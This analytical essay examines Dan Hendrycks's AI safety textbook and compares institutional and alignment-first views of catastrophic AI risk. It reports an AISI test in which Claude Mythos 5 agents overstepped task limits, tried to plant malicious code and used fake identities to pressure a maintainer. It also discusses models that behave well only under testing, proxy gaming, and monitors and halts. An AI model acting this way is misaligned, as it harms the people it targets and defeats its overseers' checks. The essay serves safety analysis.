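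Hendrycks says the equation is meant to convey that raising any factor raises the risk and lowering any factor reduces it, though he does not intend it to be mathematically rigorous. It adds up hazards separately, while much of his chapter is about hazards that interact. He also suggests dividing the risk by people's ability to recover, which makes the risk of extinction astronomically large or infinite. Halving an infinite risk leaves it infinite, so the formula then cannot show which precaution would help more against the disasters that worry him most.

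### From a race to a stolen model

Hendrycks illustrates how hazards interact with the example of a company that saves money on security and has its AI system stolen. If someone then uses the system to release a deadly pathogen, the AI race has contributed to the deaths by making malicious use more likely, even though the company never released an unsafe product.

A shared cause can greatly increase the combined risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that someone steals the model and a 5 percent chance that the thief then causes a pandemic, which makes the combined risk 0.5 percent. If the race weakens security and doubles the chance of theft, the combined risk doubles to 1 percent. If the race also doubles the thief's chance of success, by making the model more capable before anyone has prepared defences, the combined risk reaches 2 percent, four times the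 original figure.

Hendrycks concludes from cases like this that broad interventions may work better than narrow ones. The example doesn't quite support him, because preventing any one event in the chain would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Strict security at the few companies with the most dangerous models is a narrow measure, and it could do this even if the race continued. The better argument for broad measures is that there are many such chains of events and nobody can list them all in advance.

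### Schedule pressure and the Challenger disaster

Hendrycks opens his account of organizational risks with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart about 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then, so he uses the disaster to argue that organisations can fail badly "even when there is no urgent need to compete".

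The official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that the United States' reliance on the shuttle as its main means of reaching space put NASA under relentless pressure to fly more often. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. It was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites.

Commercial pressure also affected the decision to launch. The evening before the flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather might make the boosters' rubber seals fail. Their managers overruled them. The commission concluded that the managers had changed the company's advice at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

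Hendrycks is right about the Soviet Union but wrong to treat Challenger as a disaster without competitive pressure. A few pages later, he blames a launch culture that put "maintaining the pace of launches" ahead of safety. Chernobyl suits his argument better, because an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at a state-run reactor with no commercial rival. Challenger is stronger evidence that his "AI race" and "organizational risk" can be the same problem, seen from outside and inside an organisation, since outside pressure on NASA led to a deadline for its engineers.

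### OpenAI's pause and its culture

In October 2026, David Robinson made a similar complaint about OpenAI. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its launches and had just resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work as rigorously as nuclear plants do.

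OpenAI was already changing its practices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August the company paused some work and began rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

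On 18 November the company described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

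These changes fit Hendrycks's account fairly well. Offline training loosens the coupling between a faulty model and the outside world, and a halt within 35 seconds is much better than letting a fault run overnight, as the reward error did. Perrow would probably point out that the monitors and automatic stops make the system more complex. When a halt is not automatic, someone must still be willing to interrupt an expensive training run on uncertain evidence. That willingness depends on culture, which Robinson criticised.

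His main objection was to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models, finding problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that the failures are growing as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

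Hendrycks recommends learning from failure, along with slow releases that give people time to find hidden flaws. But learning from failure works only while the failures are small enough to survive, so Robinson's point about their growing scale is the important one. Robinson is only one witness, though his job gave him an unusually good view of how the company prepared its launches.

OpenAI accepts part of the comparison with nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, the company says developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It would like these documents to amount to "safety cases", the structured, evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use, but treats this as an aspiration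 because each new level of capability adds complexity, making such arguments harder to prove than in aviation or nuclear power. Critics of copying high reliability organisations point to the same obstacle. Robinson could fairly reply that a company has a reason to wait if it cannot yet make its case.

The pause also complicates Hendrycks's view of competition, because OpenAI put safety first for a time. It held back its most important work for 11 days, despite what it called a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But it did so only after an incident, and it has since asked for common rules, arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

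### Do the beliefs of employees matter?

Hendrycks writes in the book that the values of safety-minded employees "do not stand a chance" against competitive pressure. Yet in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay AI Frontiers published on 9 September 2026, he argues that the beliefs of people at AI companies could help cause human extinction.

Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. If AI systems became conscious and could produce far more happiness than people from the same resources, this view might favour giving them nearly everything. Hendrycks says many influential people in the AI industry hold views inspired by utilitarianism. He imagines the public voting to keep AI under human control, and utilitarian employees then releasing a system capable of taking power because they think the voters have made a terrible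 mistake.

He calls such beliefs an "insider threat". He suggests that the US government may have good reason to block these employees' influence once AI can do more of the research and companies depend less on individual experts.

There is little evidence for the threat. Hendrycks cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to people. Someone can hold that view without acting on it, and Hendrycks gives no example of an employee who has tried to. He also allows that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction, but argues that they might accept some risk of it for the sake of a much happier universe.

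Readers discussed the essay under a post called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for the movement that Hendrycks links to these beliefs. The poster praised the essay as well informed but later rejected its conclusions. One commenter said the movement is almost obsessively concerned about human extinction, and that a utilitarian may doubt whether AI systems would be happy at all. Another noted that a misaligned AI would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wanted AI to inherit the universe would have to solve alignment first.

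A commenter also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, as a slave owner might have done. This is a fair criticism of his moral argument. But his political argument does not require utilitarianism to be false, since a small group has no right to gamble with everyone's survival even for a true theory.

Competition could defeat good values and spare dangerous ones, partly because it mainly penalises delay. It has less effect on choices that put a company at little disadvantage, such as which moral outlook to train into a model. Beliefs can also survive because they fit what the market rewards. Someone who welcomes AI as humanity's successor, for example, has less reason to slow down. A company with a long lead has more freedom to follow its leaders' convictions.

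This reconciles the two positions only if Hendrycks drops the book's strong wording. Good values can also guide choices that require little sacrifice, and a company with a long lead has time to be careful. A more defensible claim is that companies usually set their values aside when acting on them would mean a large loss of speed. His advice on safety culture already depends on this weaker claim, because there would be little point in building such a culture if competition always destroyed it.

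The essay also departs from the lesson of the spilled drinks, because Hendrycks concentrates on the sharp end by looking for employees with dangerous beliefs. A blunt-end remedy would be to hire people with a wider range of views and to divide authority so that no small group could release a powerful model alone. The book recommends both kinds of measure. They would also restrain a manager who had no dangerous beliefs but was in a hurry, and they wouldn't require a government to judge anyone's philosophy.

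## How the framing relates to views centred on alignment

Many researchers who fear an AI catastrophe put the technical problem first. In their view, even a careful company with no rivals would be in danger if it built a system far more intelligent than people, because nobody knows how to give such a system safe goals. Institutions can decide who builds it and when, but those decisions would not show anyone how to make its goals safe.

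People have long described alignment as a technical problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience, said of alignment in a New York Times interview, "that's a technical problem". The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes the remark critically. But Bostrom was speaking about alignment, not AI safety as a whole, so Hendrycks could agree with him and still disagree about how much of the danger comes from that problem.

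### The case for putting alignment first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the starkest case for treating alignment as the central problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman system to end up with goals its developers never wanted and to pursue them at humanity's expense, leaving no second chance. They expect this outcome however careful the builder is, hence the "anyone" in the title.

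However, they want a political remedy, an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI, because they don't expect researchers to solve alignment in time. They therefore ask more of governments than Hendrycks does in his textbook, though his call for a pause in November 2026 brought him closer to them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more cautious. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he asks his audience to judge separately whether superintelligent agents might become able to disempower all humans permanently and whether they might be motivated to do so. Someone who finds the first claim far-fetched can still agree that, if agents did gain this ability, everyone's future would depend on what they chose to do.

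Carlsmith grants that parts of the problem outside the technical level are "also crucially important". He sets aside gradual disempowerment to concentrate on violent takeover. Hendrycks covers both risks, including a future in which people hand over control for decades before anything visibly goes wrong.

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the worry is that training rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from helping people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading.

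Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen in his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help find the answer while they are improving rapidly. He also has worries about institutions that he considers urgent. He fears that thieves could take a powerful model while its developer was delaying release for safety reasons, and that the companies' governance is too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

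### What Hendrycks accepts from this view

Hendrycks accepts most of the technical case. His discussion of power-seeking in the book's first chapter, *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws heavily on an earlier essay by Carlsmith. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a robot to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so even this trivial goal gives it a reason to stay on.

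He also discusses proxy gaming at length. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system on a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets. The system found a place where it could hit three targets repeatedly, which scored more than completing the course would have, even though it crashed into other boats and caught fire. In another case, software used on real patients estimated how ill they were from their past healthcare costs, although less money was spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs. As a result, it identified fewer than half of the black patients it should have picked out for extra care. Hendrycks expects more intelligent systems to find more of these loopholes.

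Deception makes such failures harder to catch. Volkswagen's engine software reduced emissions only under laboratory test conditions, and Hendrycks fears that an AI system could likewise behave well only while people were checking it. Teaching it more about human values would not necessarily help, since, as he observes, sociopaths can understand morality without acting on it.

At the end of Chapter 3, Hendrycks admits that people "do not know how to instill our values robustly" in AI systems, and that they cannot predict future systems or reliably evaluate existing ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could have written much the same, but Hendrycks recommends further research with some optimism. One method, representation control, adjusts a model's internal workings, for example to make it more honest. Another, machine unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, such as parts of virology, though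 a model might easily relearn it.

### Systemic safety and the side effects of research

The book's term "systemic safety" is narrower than "sociotechnical". Hendrycks introduced it in his February 2023 talk by saying that better institutions should help, but in the book it mainly means using AI to defend society against dangers that AI may increase. He suggests using AI for cybersecurity, detecting disease, screening orders for synthetic DNA, checking facts, and forecasting political events so that leaders are less likely to escalate a conflict by accident. He adds that better ventilation and stocks of masks might do even more against pandemics. These measures could make society more resilient, but they would leave AI companies' incentives largely unchanged.

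Hendrycks also warns that safety research can make AI more dangerous by speeding up its general capabilities. He calls this side effect a "general capabilities externality", and RLHF is his main example. Researchers developed it to improve safety, but it also made language models better at carrying out users' requests. An article in The Gradient similarly criticises the method as "almost exactly tailored to build better products".

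Improvements in safety are hard to separate from improvements in general capability. Hendrycks reports correlations above 0.8 between language models' scores in subjects as different as philosophy, mathematics and biology. A model that improves in general will therefore improve on many tests, perhaps including tests labelled "safety". He wants researchers to measure both, and to prefer work that improves safety without much improving general capability. He says this is possible because years of research made image classifiers more resistant to deliberately misleading pictures without making them more accurate overall.

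This is sound advice, but RLHF also shows how hard it is to follow. A model that misunderstands instructions is less useful and less safe, so correcting the fault improves both usefulness and safety. Hendrycks conceded in the talk that language models' grasp of common-sense morality had made him less worried that they would wildly misread instructions. A gain in capability is most harmful when companies rush to exploit it. If they used it slowly, or used it to study safety, the same research might be well worth its side effects.

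### Whether alignment is necessary or sufficient

If a state's leaders ordered their perfectly obedient superhuman AI to disable a nuclear-armed neighbour's defences, the neighbour might notice the attack and launch its missiles. The AI would have done exactly what its owners intended, so alignment in the ordinary sense would not have been sufficient to prevent the catastrophe.

If alignment instead meant acting in the interests of all humanity, the AI would refuse. But someone would still have to decide what those interests are, and a reckless state would have good reason to build an AI that obeyed the state instead. Krueger describes a similar dilemma. Power becomes extremely concentrated if superhuman AI follows its developer, but if it follows each of its users, the result may look more like anarchy, because people could suddenly exploit weaknesses in laws and norms that nobody had been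 clever enough to exploit before.

A well-governed company with no rivals and plenty of money could still release a deceptive model, even if any engineer could stop a launch and outside experts reviewed every model. The model might be able to tell when people were testing it, pass every test, and pursue other goals after release. The company's procedures, though good, would not distinguish it from a safe model. Hendrycks tells a similar story in the first chapter of the book, in which people discover the problem only after shutting the system down has become extremely damaging.

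Good governance is therefore not sufficient either. This does not quite show that alignment is necessary, because the company could have kept the model isolated or decided not to build it. Carlsmith mentions limiting an AI system's options and monitoring it as another technical approach, separate from shaping its motives. This may work for systems that people can still understand and contain, but it is much less promising for superhuman ones. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who shared the stage with Christiano, compared supervising such systems to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. Alignment is probably necessary if people build superhuman AI and give it real power, but they could avoid needing it by not doing so.

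A rough formula shows how the two views can lead to different priorities. Let *s* be the chance that governments stop anyone from building superhuman AI. If they don't, let *a* be the chance that researchers find a working alignment method in time, and *g* the chance that developers then adopt it and the systems' owners use them responsibly.

Chance of avoiding catastrophe = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *a* × *g*

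Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 10 percent, *a* is 50 percent and *g* is 20 percent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 19 percent. Raising *g* by 20 percentage points increases that chance to 28 percent, while raising *a* by the same amount increases it only to about 23 percent. On these numbers, more of the extra effort should go to institutions if both improvements take the same effort.

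But if *a* is only 2 percent, as a pessimist might think, even perfect governance of the technology raises the total to at most about 12 percent. Stopping development then matters far more than regulating it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares conclude. The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI, and its terms affect one another. For example, better evidence about alignment might make governments more or less willing to stop.

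### Krueger's ditch of danger

Krueger argues that progress on alignment can temporarily increase the danger. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they ask. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and profitable before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger calls this middle stage the "ditch of danger".

Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. The owner would receive all the profit but bear almost none of the expected harm. Krueger says he hopes he would refuse, but if many people had such an opportunity, some would surely take it.

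Someone who puts alignment first can answer that better alignment is also the way to deal with competitive pressure. If researchers make safe systems nearly as cheap and capable as unsafe ones, companies will have much less to gain by cutting corners on safety, and competition will do less harm. Aligned systems might also help with coordination, perhaps by checking whether states are keeping an agreement or by finding terms that both sides would accept. This is a serious reply because it doesn't require companies to become unselfish.

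Views centred on alignment do require the cost of safety to fall far enough. Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system aligned, because it suggests that a developer can simply pay and be safe. The developer must also establish that the system is safe, which may take people weeks of discussion while a rival's AI makes decisions in milliseconds. Knowledge doesn't guarantee action either, and Krueger points to climate change, on which scientists have agreed for roughly 40 years. An aligned system can help with coordination only if someone builds it before the race becomes too dangerous, so Christiano's worries about stolen models matter even to people who are optimistic about alignment.

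### The Claude Mythos 5 test

A test in July 2026 provides a real case for comparing the two views. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked AI agents to find protected data in a simulated computer network. To measure what the models could do, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its Claude Mythos 5 model. The other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and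 AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Christiano used this episode in Toronto as an example of a system that treats people as obstacles to its task, and misalignment does seem to explain the conduct well, since nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's researchers later repeated the scenario in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This resembles Hendrycks's point about sociopaths, since the model could identify the harm and still attack.

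The agent could reach a real person because AISI had chosen to allow internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it on 28 July, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. This looks much like the drift into failure that Hendrycks describes, and it happened in a public institute that was not selling a model.

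The setup may also have influenced the agent's behaviour. In some runs, AISI misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. But agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions, so this error doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI could not establish exactly when the agent understood that its actions were real, which leaves some doubt about how deliberate the deception was. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems wise, since a model that mistakes real people for imaginary ones is also dangerous.

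Either remedy would probably have prevented this incident, because the agent could not have contacted the maintainer without internet access, and a model that respected the limits of its task would not have tried. But restricting access would have left the model's tendencies unchanged, and perhaps undiscovered until a customer gave it similar freedom. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm however models behave, and it has also investigated how alignment failures contributed. This supports Hendrycks's broad approach for present systems. It doesn't answer the worry about superhuman systems, because the agents in this test did not try to break out of the secure environment, and a careful human reviewer still stopped the worst attempt.

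### How the book was received

Hendrycks's attention to both sides of the problem has attracted support from technical researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, endorsed the textbook, as did Krueger and the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak recommended it even to readers who disagree with some of its arguments. Endorsements are a form of publicity and tend to be favourable, so they show that these researchers consider the book worth reading, but not that they accept its ranking of the risks.

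The more critical responses address parts of Hendrycks's wider work rather than the textbook as a whole. Boudry and Friederich challenged his use of natural selection, and the forum discussion of *Suicidal Compassion* concerned his later attack on utilitarianism. Enrolment in CAIS's course shows that the book found an audience, but not whether the students came to agree with it.
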